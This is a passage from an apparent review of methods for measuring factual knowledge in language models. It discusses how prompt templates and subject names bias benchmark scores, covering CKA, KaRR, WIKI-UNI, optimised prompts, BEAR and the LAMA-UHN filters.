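- Linda Zagzebski requires the believer to arrive at the truth by aiming at it in the right way, and not by accident.

Zagzebski's definition of knowledge strongly supports filtering. Fierro and colleagues describe the filter in *Hopping Too Late* as a step in the right direction because it removes answers that the model reaches without essential parts of the question. They would also want evidence from inside the model that it recalled the answer. In their survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, Zagzebski's definition had the most support among the philosophers, 62% of whom agreed with it, compared with 57% of the computer scientists.

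Sartwell's definition also requires a model's answers to be consistent with each other. Llama 3 8B correctly answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs. Because these answers contradict each other, under this definition the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. Subject-only and template-only baselines would not detect the contradiction.

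Guesses can be defended on the grounds that a well-founded prior is itself information about the world. People called Jean really are more likely than most to speak French, and the model learned this from text about real people. Poerner and colleagues themselves call a name "a useful prior" for a person's native language. J. L. Austin's definition gives this view some support, since it counts a belief as knowledge if it helps the believer make correct and relevant predictions. By that standard, a guess from a name has some value, because someone who expects Jean Marais to speak French will usually also be right about his nationality. In the survey, 60% of philosophers disagreed with this definition, while computer scientists were split, with 36% against and 31% in favour.

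The reply is right about what the model has learned, but that is a different fact from the one about Jean Marais. A model can correctly learn that people called Jean often speak French without learning anything about Marais. The same sort of reasoning from a name gives the wrong answer for Daniel Ceccaldi. Someone who only needs a likely answer can accept the prior and its error rate, but this isn't enough for someone who wants to find or edit the stored fact about Marais, since the model may not have stored one.

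The defence also works better for names than for templates. A preference for "French" after "The native language of [X] is" may reflect the sort of people English-language texts describe that way, but it is a poor estimate for people in general, most of whom do not speak French. It is right 60% of the time in LAMA because of which facts the test contains.

### Contrastive Knowledge Assessment

The scores so far all treat an answer as right or wrong, so a correct object with a probability of 0.90 gets the same credit as one with 0.20 if both rank first. Ratio scores instead divide the probability of the correct object on the full prompt by its probability on an input that lacks some of the information. A ratio of 1 means the missing information made no difference, and a ratio of 4 means it made the object four times as likely.

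Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, introduced Contrastive Knowledge Assessment (CKA). They keep the subject and change the relation to a wrong one, r′:

CKA(s, r, o) = (P(o | s, r) + α) / (average over r′ of P(o | s, r′) + α).

Each relation has three handwritten wrong templates that contradict its meaning but take the same type of answer. For "[X] is the subclass of [Y]", one could be "[X] is the parent class of [Y]". The score is a ratio of two probabilities, with a small constant α added to both to keep the ratio from becoming huge when they are tiny. A fact counts as stored correctly if its score is at least 1. α does not affect that decision, because adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction cannot move it across 1.

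Dong and colleagues give the example of Adi Shankara, an Indian philosopher. The model's first choice for "Adi Shankara is affiliated with the ___ religion" is "Hindu", which is correct, so the model gets a point under LAMA's scoring. But "Hindu" is also its first choice for "Adi Shankara is against the ___ religion". The CKA score is 0.98, as it would be, for example, if the probability of "Hindu" were 0.49 with the right relation and 0.50 with the wrong ones. Dong and colleagues therefore count the fact as not learned, and attribute the correct answer to how often "Hindu" and "Adi Shankara" occur together.

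That conclusion may be too harsh. Text about Adi Shankara mentions Hinduism because he was a Hindu thinker, so a model that had stored this fact could still produce "Hindu" after "is against the". The score shows that the model didn't use the difference between the two sentences, but not whether it lacks the fact or merely misread "against".

Dong and colleagues applied CKA to two sizes of T5, a model that fills in blanks by generating text. T5-base failed on 48.1% of the facts in a set of 100 and on 51.3% in a set of 1,000. T5-large failed on 46.2% and 45.0%, respectively. They concluded that the models store nearly half of these facts incorrectly.

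The threshold of 1 makes these numbers hard to interpret. If a model ignored the relation entirely, the right and wrong templates would differ only by random variation in wording. It would score below 1 about half the time and so appear to know about half the facts. T5-base fails at close to that rate, so passing the test is weak evidence that it knows a fact.

CKA also doesn't correct for the template's own influence, because the wrong relations control only for the subject. Suppose "[X] was born in" gives "London" a probability of 0.20 for every subject, and the wrong templates give it 0.05. Everyone born in London then gets a score of about 4, including people who never appeared in the model's training data.

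### KaRR

The Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio (KaRR), which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses both controls by combining the effect of the relation with the effect of the subject:

KaRR = √( P(o | s, r)/P(o | s) × P(o | s, r)/P(o | r) ).

KaRR is the geometric mean of the two ratios, which is the square root of their product. Suppose a model gives "French" a probability of 0.60 on the full prompt, 0.15 when the input names only the subject, and 0.30 when it states only the relation. The ratios are 0.60/0.15 = 4 and 0.60/0.30 = 2, so KaRR is √8, or about 2.8.

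To calculate these probabilities, Dong and colleagues add up the probabilities of different names for the same thing, such as "playwright" and "dramatist", and use almost six paraphrased templates per relation on average. Their test covers 10,691 facts from 600 relations. A fact counts as known if its KaRR is above 22, and a model's score is the percentage of facts it knows. Scores ranged from 3.2% for T5-large to 23.1% for OPT-175B.

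Dong and colleagues chose the threshold of 22 so that the proportion of 200 sampled facts GPT-2 XL knew would be the same under KaRR as under human ratings. They then used this threshold for all 20 models. The scores are therefore better suited to comparing models than to estimating how many facts any one of them knows.

Four invented cases show what the formula rewards:

| Case | P(o given s and r) | P(o given s) | P(o given r) | KaRR | Is o the top answer? |
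|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.8 | yes |
| The subject adds nothing | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.60 | 2.8 | yes |
| The model is certain | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 4.7 | yes |
| A rare answer | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 40 | no, if another has 0.30 |

When the template alone gives "French" the full 0.60, the subject adds nothing, so the model has shown no knowledge of the person. KaRR is still 2.8, because the geometric mean lets a large ratio for the relation make up for a ratio of 1 for the subject. Reporting the two ratios separately would reveal this. The combined score can also hide a weak subject effect in real models. The 13-billion-parameter WizardLM scored 16.9 overall but only 1.1 when Dong and colleagues used the subject's ratio alone.

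Even a model that is certain of a fact cannot have a KaRR above 1/√(P(o | s) × P(o | r)), because a probability cannot exceed 1. A fact can therefore pass the threshold of 22 only if the geometric mean of its two baseline probabilities is below about 0.045. By this definition, no model could be credited with knowing that Jean Marais spoke French if both the name and the template made "French" a likely answer. Dong and colleagues estimate the probabilities by sampling, so their scores may not follow the limit exactly. But common and guessable facts are still the hardest to get credit for, as they are with filters.

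In the last case, the model gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.02. This is 40 times either baseline, so the fact passes easily, even though the model's top answer is something else. CKA has the same property. "Germany shares border with Czech Republic" scored 4.45, but the model's top three answers were France, Russia and Austria. Dong, Dai and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a country can have many neighbours and only one can come first. That is fair for borders, but a person has only one birthplace, so a high ratio with a wrong top answer there means that the model has some information about the fact but not enough to rank the correct answer first.

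Dong and colleagues also considered subtracting the baseline probability instead of dividing by it. They treat the two methods as equivalent apart from the threshold, but the methods can rank facts differently whatever the threshold. A rise from 0.30 to 0.60 is a difference of 0.30 and a ratio of 2, while a rise from 0.0005 to 0.02 is a difference of about 0.02 and a ratio of 40. Subtraction therefore ranks the first fact higher, and division ranks the second higher.

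### How well does KaRR match human judgement?

To check KaRR, Dong and colleagues had three people write prompts for 410 facts and revise them until GPT-2 XL completed them with the right type of answer, such as a city for a birthplace. This produced 4,140 prompts. Three other people marked each completion as right or wrong, and the average mark for a fact was its human score.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of fact pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

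| Method | Kendall's tau with human scores | False facts counted as known |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, top answer | 0.17 | 3.81% |
| LAMA, top ten | 0.08 | 64.29% |
| Consistency across paraphrases | 0.22 | 2.66% |
| Average probability over several prompts | 0.32 | 0.00% |
| KaRR | 0.43 | 1.94% |

If there were no ties, KaRR's tau of 0.43 would mean that it agreed with the human raters on the order of 71.5% of pairs, and LAMA's tau of 0.17 would mean 58.5%. LAMA's top-1 score is at some disadvantage because it can only be 0 or 1, so it cannot rank facts that have the same score. Averaging the probability over several prompts, without a baseline, gives a tau of 0.32. More than half of KaRR's lead over LAMA could therefore come from using probabilities and several prompts, and the rest from the division.

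The human scores are also an imperfect standard. Agreement between the raters was moderate, with a kappa of 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. More importantly, the raters judged only whether the completions were correct. If GPT-2 XL completed every prompt about Jean Marais with "French" because of his first name, the model would still get full marks. The comparison therefore shows that KaRR tracks how reliably a model gives the right answer, but it doesn't test whether KaRR separates memory from guessing.

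The right-hand column comes from an experiment that relates more directly to prompt bias. Dong and colleagues took 100 facts from each of the 14 relations with usable template-only completions, and made them false by replacing the correct object with one of the model's top completions for the template alone. A score that measured only knowledge should reject all of these false statements.

LAMA's top-ten scoring accepted nearly two thirds of the false facts, since a commonly predicted answer will often be in the top ten for any subject. Top-1 scoring accepted only 3.81% of them, but it accepted the same share of the true facts, so it did not distinguish true from false on these relations. KaRR accepted 1.94% of the false facts and about 16.9% of the true ones. Averaging over several prompts accepted no false facts and about 7.5% of the true ones. So dividing by the baselines let KaRR accept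 more true facts than averaging did, but also a few false ones, though the balance also depends on where each threshold is set.

This experiment tests wrong answers that the template favours. The harder cases in the ten-person example are persons 1 to 4, where the template and the name both favour the right answer, and no set of false facts can show how a score should treat these cases.

### Scores that compare answers or add information

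Other scores compare the correct object with its rivals, which avoids the problem of a wrong answer ranking first. *Inside-Out* (2025) pairs correct answers to a question with wrong ones of the same type, such as "Paris" with "New York", and checks which the model scores higher. It defines perfect knowledge of a fact as ranking every pair correctly for every wording of the question. A fact like the rare answer in the table fails this test because another answer has a probability of 0.30. But the definition has no baseline, so a model that preferred "French" to every other language for every subject would count as having perfect knowledge of every French speaker's language.

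*Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Pezeshkpour, 2023) compares the full prompt with an input that contains more information instead of less. This input states the fact before asking for it, as in "Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama. Barack Obama is married to". If the model already knew the fact, its probabilities should hardly change, so a smaller change gives a higher score. Pezeshkpour tested the score by training BERT and T5 on statements with more and more words missing, then checking whether it was higher for facts the models had seen in fuller form. The best version of the score ordered 74.5% of pairs correctly for BERT and 67.8% for T5, compared with 51.6% and 30.9% for a score based on the right answer's rank.

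A model that is only guessing would also pass this test if its guess were confident. If the name "Jean" already leads a model to assign nearly all its probability to "French", then giving it the fact that Jean Marais's native language is French changes its prediction very little, just as it would if the model had already learned that fact.

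## How much of a benchmark score does the template alone explain?

If the template largely determines a model's answers, those answers should stay much the same when the facts change. To test this, Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI, a balanced test set for the same 41 relations as LAMA.

### Different facts, similar answers

For each relation, Cao and colleagues sampled 50,000 Wikidata facts with single-token objects and removed those whose object was not in BERT's vocabulary. They then found the median number of facts per object, deleted objects with fewer facts than that, and kept only the median number for each of the others. If the median were 8, an object with 500 facts would keep 8 of them and an object with 3 would be deleted. The resulting set has about 70,000 facts, compared with LAMA's 34,000.

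The table gives the share of facts that the most common answers account for, averaged over relations. The first two rows cover the correct answers, and the last two cover BERT-large's answers.

| | Top answer | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, LAMA | 22.04% | 39.37% | 48.03% |
| Correct answers, WIKI-UNI | 1.68% | 5.03% | 7.78% |
| BERT-large's answers, LAMA | 31.09% | 49.21% | 57.93% |
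| BERT-large's answers, WIKI-UNI | 27.12% | 44.19% | 52.18% |

BERT-large's five most frequent answers made up more than half of its output on both LAMA and WIKI-UNI, although no five answers could be correct for more than about 8% of the facts in WIKI-UNI. Its accuracy fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. For place of birth, the cities it predicted on WIKI-UNI resembled the correct answers in LAMA more than those in WIKI-UNI.

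Cao and colleagues also correlated how often the model gave each answer on one test set with how often it gave that answer on the other. The correlation was above 0.8 in more than half of the relations. Results were similar for RoBERTa-large, with correlations above 0.9 in most relations, and its accuracy fell from 23.65% to 13.59%.

The model might have repeated itself for some reason other than the template, so they also ran template-only inputs. For more than half of the relations, the resulting probabilities correlated above 0.6 with BERT-large's answers to the full prompts on WIKI-UNI. They concluded that earlier LAMA scores had mainly measured how well the templates fit LAMA's mix of answers, rather than how many facts a researcher could extract from the model.

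### What the correlations leave open

This is strong evidence that templates affect which answers BERT gives overall, but we can learn little from it about any single answer. Suppose a test has 100 people, with 25 born in each of London, Paris, Rome and Florence. The template alone gives these cities probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and on the full prompts the model answers "London" 40 times, "Paris" 30 times, "Rome" 20 times and "Florence" 10 times. The template's probabilities therefore correlate perfectly with the number of times the model gives each answer.

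A model that ignored the names and picked cities at random in these proportions would get about 25 people right. But a model with the same totals could get 80 right by correctly placing all the Londoners and Parisians, 20 of the Romans and 10 of the Florentines. It would default to the cities the template makes most likely only for the other 20 people.

The WIKI-UNI figures help to narrow this range. On a balanced test with n possible answers, any rule that ignores the subject has the same expected accuracy, however strongly it prefers some answers:

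Σ over answers o of P(rule gives o) × 1/n = 1/n.

For WIKI-UNI this averages 1.68%. BERT-large scored 16.47%, so nearly 15 points depended on the subject. Its five favourite answers could be right for at most 7.78% of the facts, so at least 8.69 points came from other answers.

On this test set, prompt bias explains a large share of BERT-large's errors but only a small part of its correct answers. The five favourites made up 52.18% of all answers, and at most 7.78% of all answers could be favourites that were correct, so at least 44.4% named a favourite for the wrong subject. The correct answers may still include guesses from name cues, which also depend on the subject.

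Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, compared the correct object's rank among a model's answers to the full prompt with its rank when they masked the subject. With LAMA's handwritten templates, the correlation between the two ranks was only 0.26. A model's overall mix of answers can therefore follow the template closely while the template predicts little about how the correct object ranks for a particular subject.

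The fall from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI may partly reflect harder facts, so it also doesn't measure how much prompt bias added to the LAMA score. LAMA's facts come from a collection that matches Wikidata triples to text, whereas Cao and colleagues sampled WIKI-UNI's facts directly from Wikidata, which includes many subjects that BERT may never have read about. Results from Xu and colleagues fit this explanation. With handwritten templates and typed scoring, BERT-base fell from 37.1% on LAMA to 20.0% on WIKI-UNI, and the much stronger Llama 2 7B fell from 51.9% to 27.5%. Both lost a little under half of their score. If prompt bias were the only cause, Llama 2 should have lost a smaller share, because it knows more facts and would guess less often.

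### How many points does the favourite answer earn?

Xu and colleagues measured the bias of each template directly. They took the probabilities P that a model gives to the candidate answers on a template-only input and compared them with a uniform distribution U, in which all candidates are equally likely. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, U) = ½ Σ P(y) log[P(y)/M(y)] + ½ Σ U(y) log[U(y)/M(y)], where M = ½(P + U).

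The divergence is 0 when the model gives every candidate answer the same probability, and it grows as the probability concentrates on fewer answers. For "[X] is affiliated with the ___ religion", BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90% with no subject filled in. If there were ten candidates and the other nine shared the remainder equally, the divergence would be 0.53 using base-2 logarithms, with which it cannot exceed 1.

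All the templates they tested were clearly biased, and BERT-large was more biased than BERT-base. But zero divergence may not be the right goal. More people speak English as a native language than Danish, so a model given no subject should not assign the two languages equal probability. The divergence also ignores which answer the template favours. A 90% preference for a common correct answer gets the same value as a 90% preference for an answer that is never right, although the first raises a benchmark score and the second lowers it.

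A second test takes account of this. Xu and colleagues found each template's favourite answer and calculated the score of a program that gives it for every subject. They did this for four kinds of template:

- LAMA's original handwritten templates.
- LPAQA, which collects candidate templates by mining text and paraphrasing, and keeps those that score best on a set of training facts.
- AutoPrompt, which searches for any string of tokens that makes the right answers to training facts more likely. The results are often unreadable, such as "[X] playingdrum concertoative electric ___" for the instrument a musician plays.
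- OptiPrompt, a method by Zhong and colleagues that replaces the words of the template with lists of numbers and adjusts them on training facts.

The results for BERT-base with typed scoring are below.

| Template | LAMA, favourite answer only | LAMA, full prompt | WIKI-UNI, favourite answer only | WIKI-UNI, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 5.23% | 37.1% | 1.05% | 20.0% |
| LPAQA | 6.36% | 38.1% | 1.70% | 19.7% |
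| AutoPrompt | 13.52% | 43.9% | 1.71% | 20.6% |
| OptiPrompt | 16.47% | 49.4% | 1.72% | 23.1% |

A full prompt could have gained at most the favourite answer's score by naming that favourite. This is 5.23 of 37.1 points, or 14% of the score, for the handwritten templates, and a third of the score for OptiPrompt. The best possible constant answers score 22.0% on LAMA, and OptiPrompt's favourites achieve about three quarters of that. WIKI-UNI is balanced, so no constant answer can score much above 1.7% on it, and the low figures there do not show that the templates are less biased.

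Handwritten templates shape many of BERT's answers but contribute only 5 points, partly because a bias helps only if the favoured answer is often correct. In LAMA's religion relation, a single answer is correct for 53.7% of the facts, but BERT-base scores 0.6% with the handwritten template under the untyped scoring that Zhong and colleagues used, so its strong preference for "Christian" adds almost nothing. A bias can also lower the score where the model might otherwise have been right. For example, BERT-base predicts that Intel developed Apple's iChat and that the ice-hockey goaltender Vladislav Tretiak plays as a midfielder.

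The other reason is that this test counts only the template's first choice. Suppose that, given the template alone, the model assigns probabilities of 0.30 to London, 0.28 to Paris and 0.25 to Rome, and that a French-sounding name is enough to move Paris to the top. The template contributed most to the answer by narrowing the choice to three cities, but the test gives it no credit because its first choice was London. The 5 points are therefore an upper limit on what the model can gain by repeating one answer, and don't include what it gains by choosing among several likely ones.

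### Do optimised templates extract more knowledge?

Petroni and colleagues interpreted LAMA scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, and optimised templates seemed to confirm this. Under untyped scoring, BERT-base rose from 31.1% with the handwritten templates to 34.1% with LPAQA, 42.2% with AutoPrompt and 48.6% with OptiPrompt. If each score is a lower bound, BERT-base stored at least almost half of LAMA's facts.

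Cao and colleagues argued that the better templates simply fit LAMA's answers better. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each template-only distribution and LAMA's correct answers, which is 0 if the two are identical and larger the more they differ. For BERT-large it averaged 12.27 with handwritten templates, which scored 30.36%. It was 10.40 with mined templates, which scored 39.49%, and 10.27 with AutoPrompt, which scored 40.36%. Individual relations provide more striking examples:

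| Relation | Template | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | x is y citizen | 0.00% | 24.67 |
| Citizenship | x returned to y | 43.58% | 6.32 |
| Work location | x used to work in y | 11.01% | 19.07 |
| Work location | x was born in y | 40.25% | 2.21 |
| Instance of | x is a y | 30.15% | 22.98 |
| Instance of | x is a small y | 52.60% | 13.98 |

The higher-scoring templates do not express their relations more accurately. "Returned to" does not indicate citizenship, and people often work somewhere other than where they were born.

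However, the KL divergence falls both when a template favours answers that are common in LAMA and when it merely elicits the right type of answer. "x is y citizen" calls for an adjective such as "Danish", but the answers in LAMA are country names, so the template would fail even if BERT had stored everyone's citizenship. "x returned to y" can be completed with a country name. Bias towards one country cannot explain its score of 43.58%, because the most common answer is right for only about 10% of these facts. BERT must be using the subject, either through the name or through an association between the person and a country.

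BERT may have reached the high score by learning only that the person and the country often appear together, without storing the person's citizenship as such. The work-location example has the same weakness. Many people work in the city where they were born, so BERT could recall the birthplace instead of the workplace and still be marked correct.

Zhong and colleagues investigated a different explanation, that optimising the templates encodes answers from the training facts in them. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt use up to 1,000 training facts per relation, none of which appears in LAMA. These facts still reveal which answers are common, even though learning that Dante was born in Florence reveals nothing about where John Donne was born. Knowing which answers are common is enough on its own to score 17.3% on LAMA.

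The words in names reveal more. Zhong and colleagues fitted a Naive Bayes classifier, which gives each object o the score

P(o | r) × P(w₁ | o) × … × P(w_k | o),

where w₁ to w_k are the tokens in the subject's name. The first factor favours common answers, and the others favour objects whose subjects have similar words in their names. This classifier contains no language model, yet it scored 24.6% on LAMA, not far below BERT-base's 31.1%. It reached 62.0% on manufacturers, where it could learn that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala, and 59.6% on membership of organisations, where "football" in a name suggests FIFA.

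To find out whether a template can absorb such patterns, they optimised templates for a version of BERT with random parameters. OptiPrompt keeps the model fixed and adjusts the template's numbers to minimise

L_r = −(1/|D_r|) × Σ over (s, o) in D_r of log P(blank = o | t_r(s)),

where D_r is the set of training facts for relation r. A random network has stored no facts, so anything it gets right must come from those training facts. OptiPrompt still scored 19.9% with it, compared with 50.8% with the real BERT-base on the same questions. Nearly all the correct answers from the random network were the most common answer to the relation.

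AutoPrompt scored 0.0% with the random network, but a random network is hard to optimise against, so this control may miss patterns that a template can exploit in a trained model. For six relations, AutoPrompt found templates that make the real BERT predict the most common answer more than 95% of the time. With one of them, "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", BERT predicts "bishop" for everyone in LAMA's relation about positions held.

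Even a readable template can change the answers in this way. With the handwritten template "[X] has the position of ___", BERT-base predicts "bishop" for 9.5% of people. LPAQA's version adds "a" before the blank, which raises the figure to 50.9%. "Bishop" is correct for 27.3% of people, and accuracy on the relation doubles from 8.0% to 16.1%. The extra word seems unlikely to have given BERT better access to the facts it stores about these people.

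Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if Naive Bayes gets it right, or if a BERT model with random parameters or random word embeddings can learn to answer it from the training facts. The scores for BERT-base on the two parts are:

| Template | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
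| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten templates by 26.7 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, while OptiPrompt beats them by 34.1 and 8.7. Zhong and colleagues see OptiPrompt's gain on the hard facts as a sign that it is better at retrieving facts from BERT as well as at learning from the training data. They acknowledge that some hard facts may be predictable from the training data in ways their three models missed.

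Their results for individual relations also suggest that part of OptiPrompt's gain comes from teaching BERT what type of answer to give. Three relations (religion, continent and citizenship) account for 39% of its average gain on hard facts. The handwritten templates score at most 3.0% on the hard facts in these relations, while OptiPrompt scores 53.0%, 50.7% and 39.0% respectively. In many of these cases the handwritten template produced the wrong type of answer, such as "Wales" for the continent Snowdon is on. Cao and colleagues found that worked examples, too, help mainly by showing the model what type of answer to give. Once the type is right, BERT can express facts it had already stored, but it also has a better chance of guessing correctly.

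Relations between countries and their capitals are a useful check because each capital belongs to one country, so guessing a common answer cannot raise the score. Optimisation did not help on these relations. BERT-base scored 68.0% with the handwritten templates, 65.0% with LPAQA, 58.0% with AutoPrompt and 59.6% with OptiPrompt. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few templates work well for capitals and that these are hard to find by optimisation.

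Wang and colleagues tried making the answers in the training facts less uneven. They measured bias as the entropy of the ten highest-scoring answers when the subject is missing, which is about 2.3 if the ten are equally likely and lower if the model gives some of them more probability. It averaged 2.08 for the handwritten templates, 1.90 for AutoPrompt and 1.75 for P-tuning, a method similar to OptiPrompt. They then reduced the two most common answers in each relation's training facts to the frequency of the third. P-tuning's entropy rose to 1.92, meaning less bias, and its LAMA accuracy fell from 49.4% to 48.8%. Prefix-tuning's accuracy fell further, from 47.5% to 42.3%.

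They blame the lower accuracy on the smaller training set. Some of the drop may instead be accuracy that the templates had gained by favoring common answers. P-tuning lost so little accuracy that an excess of the two most common training answers can explain very little of its 20-point lead over the handwritten templates. But the experiment did not rebalance the other answers or control for the words in names.

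In the full-prompt scores from Xu and colleagues, OptiPrompt leads the handwritten templates by 12.3 points on LAMA but by only 3.1 points on WIKI-UNI, where favoring common answers no longer helps. Together with the gain on hard facts, this suggests that OptiPrompt elicits some additional knowledge, but only a fraction of what its LAMA score implies.

### A balanced test for newer models

WIKI-UNI corrects the imbalance between answers, but like LAMA, it allows only single-token answers, and Wiland and colleagues point out that seven of its 41 relations contain more than half of its facts. Their balanced test set, BEAR, has 7,731 facts in 60 relations of more even size. Most relations have between 5 and 25 possible answers, and 14 one-to-one relations have 60 each. They also excluded entities whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023, so a low score is less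 likely to be due to obscure subjects.

Random choice scores 4.7% on BEAR. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest from the template alone. If the facts it doesn't know are spread evenly over the possible answers, it will score about k + (1 − k) × 4.7%. By this formula, k is 14.4% for BERT-base, which scores 18.4%, and 65.3% for Llama-2-13B, which scores 66.9%. Under this assumption, guessing from the template adds very little to either score.

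In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested newer models on BEAR. They added two templates to the original three for each relation and averaged over all five, which gives slightly lower scores than the original method. Gemma-7B, for instance, scored 62.4% in their tests and 63.7% in those by Wiland and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | BEAR accuracy | Reported by |
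|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 26.2% | Wiland and colleagues |
| OPT-30B | 30 billion | 47.9% | Wiland and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 62.4% | Wiland and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 65.4% | Wiland and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 8 billion | 62.2% | Kissling and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 12 billion | 53.9% | Kissling and colleagues |
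| Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | 9 billion | 51.0% | Kissling and colleagues |

Newer models do not always do better, as the last two rows show. Those models may store fewer of these facts, or their instruction tuning may have changed the likelihood they assign to such plain statements, which BEAR measures.

A template alone can't earn many points on a balanced benchmark, but its wording can still lower a model's score. BERT-base's accuracy on capitals drops by about 80% when "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]" replaces "The capital of [X] is [Y]". Some countries' governments sit outside the capital, but too few to explain such a large drop. Llama 2 models score equally well with both templates.

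Even on balanced tests, the number of possible answers also affects the score. On BEAR's one-to-one relations, GPT-2 large scored about 49% when Kissling and colleagues gave it five options per question, and about 20% on the original test with all 60. Random guessing would score 20% and 1.7%, respectively.

Kissling and colleagues mainly tested whether models are more confident when they are right. They converted each model's scores for the possible answers into probabilities and treated the highest as its confidence. Confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 45 percentage points in BERT-base, mostly because the model was too confident, and by 9 points in Llama-3.1-8B. BERT often gives high probabilities to wrong answers too, so a high probability is a poor sign that it has recalled a fact.

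A balanced test can also reveal which answers a model favours. Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2024), in *LM-Pub-Quiz*, averaged models' probabilities over all the subjects in BEAR's continent relation. Every continent is correct equally often, so a model that put all its probability on the correct answers would give each continent the same average. RoBERTa-base leaned towards South America and Antarctica, while GPT-2 and Mistral-7B leaned towards Europe. Mistral-7B's averages were much closer to equal, but its accuracy was 98%, compared with 62% for GPT-2 and 45% for RoBERTa-base, which left it almost no room to overuse any answer. The template alone may still bias Mistral-7B towards Europe, and only a template-only input could show that.

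BEAR scores also rise with how often a model has read about a fact. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on English Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the object of each BEAR fact. The models got 79% to 89% of facts right when there were at least 1,024 such sentences, and 26% to 33% when there were fewer. This is what one would expect if correct answers came mostly from memory. The researchers then fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after x sentences:

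F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀/(1 + x)^α).

Here α measures how quickly a particular model learns, and the best values for the other two terms were L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88. At x = 0, the formula predicts that the models get about 12% of facts right without having read any matching sentences, more than twice the rate expected from chance. Christoph and colleagues suggest that their simple counting method missed some sentences and that the models guessed from related facts.

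A more direct test is to remove the relevant sentences and train the model again. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) do this with BEAR, training one model on a whole collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that contain a given fact. They count the fact as learned from those sentences only if the first model ranks the right answer above all the others and the second does not. Only 601 of BEAR's 7,731 subject–object pairs occurred together more than ten times in their 5.6 billion tokens of general text, so they trained another model on Wikipedia. If a model trained without the sentences containing a fact still gives the right answer, the subject's name or other related text may have been enough.

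## How often does the subject's name give the answer away?

A balanced test set stops a model from scoring well by repeating the same answer, but the model can still guess from the subject's name. The quiz contestant did this for Jean Marais and Daniel Ceccaldi and got one of them right. BERT-base did worse, getting one out of four right on a longer quiz in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019), the first version of the *E-BERT* paper. It gave Albanian as the native language of Orane Demazis and Kurdish as that of Kad Merad, though both are French actors.

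Four hand-picked names can't show how often this happens. To measure it, Poerner and colleagues built LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), a version of LAMA without the facts that are easy to guess from the subject's name.

### The string filter and the name filter

The string filter deletes a fact if the answer appears anywhere in the subject's name, ignoring capitalization. For example, it deletes the fact that a lenticular galaxy is a subclass of galaxy. It deletes 12% of the facts in the T-REx and Google-RE parts of LAMA, concentrated in a few relations. It deletes 81% of the facts about manufacturers, 75% of those about what something is named after, and 73% of those about the jurisdiction of a law or institution.

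The name filter looks for subtler cues in the names of people. It works as follows for the fact that Tommy Nilsson's native language is Swedish:

1. Split the name at the space, into "Tommy" and "Nilsson".
2. Give BERT-base the prompt "[X] is a common name in the following language: [MASK]." once for each part.
3. Delete the fact if the correct answer is among BERT's top three for either part.

"Swedish" ranks outside the top three for "Tommy" but first for "Nilsson", so the filter deletes the fact. Poerner and colleagues applied the filter to seven relations about people's languages, nationalities, birthplaces and places of death, replacing "language" with "city" or "country" where necessary. This removed a further 7% of the original facts.

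The table shows accuracy under untyped scoring, averaged over relations. The last column is for a variant of BERT-base that receives a vector for the subject instead of its name.

| Test set | Facts | BERT-base with names | BERT-base with entity vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 39,600 | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| After the string filter | about 34,800 | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| After both filters (LAMA-UHN) | about 32,000 | 20.2% | 28.2% |

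BERT lost 9 points, nearly a third of its score. The string filter caused most of that loss, and more than half of the filter's effect came from four relations (named after, manufacturer, jurisdiction and subclass). On the manufacturer relation, BERT fell from 85.6% to 31.4%.

### Why the entity vectors matter

BERT's lower score does not by itself prove that it was using the names. The deleted facts may just have been easier, for example because they were about famous people or had common answers such as Paris, in which case deleting them would lower any model's score.

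The variant with entity vectors is a control for this. Poerner and colleagues took the vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, a method that gives every word and every Wikipedia page a list of numbers. It learns a page's vector from the links between pages and from the words that appear around mentions of the page's subject. BERT cannot use these vectors directly because its own word vectors are arranged differently, so the researchers fitted a linear map W that converts one kind into the other:

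W = argmin Σ over words x of ‖W·F(x) − E(x)‖²,

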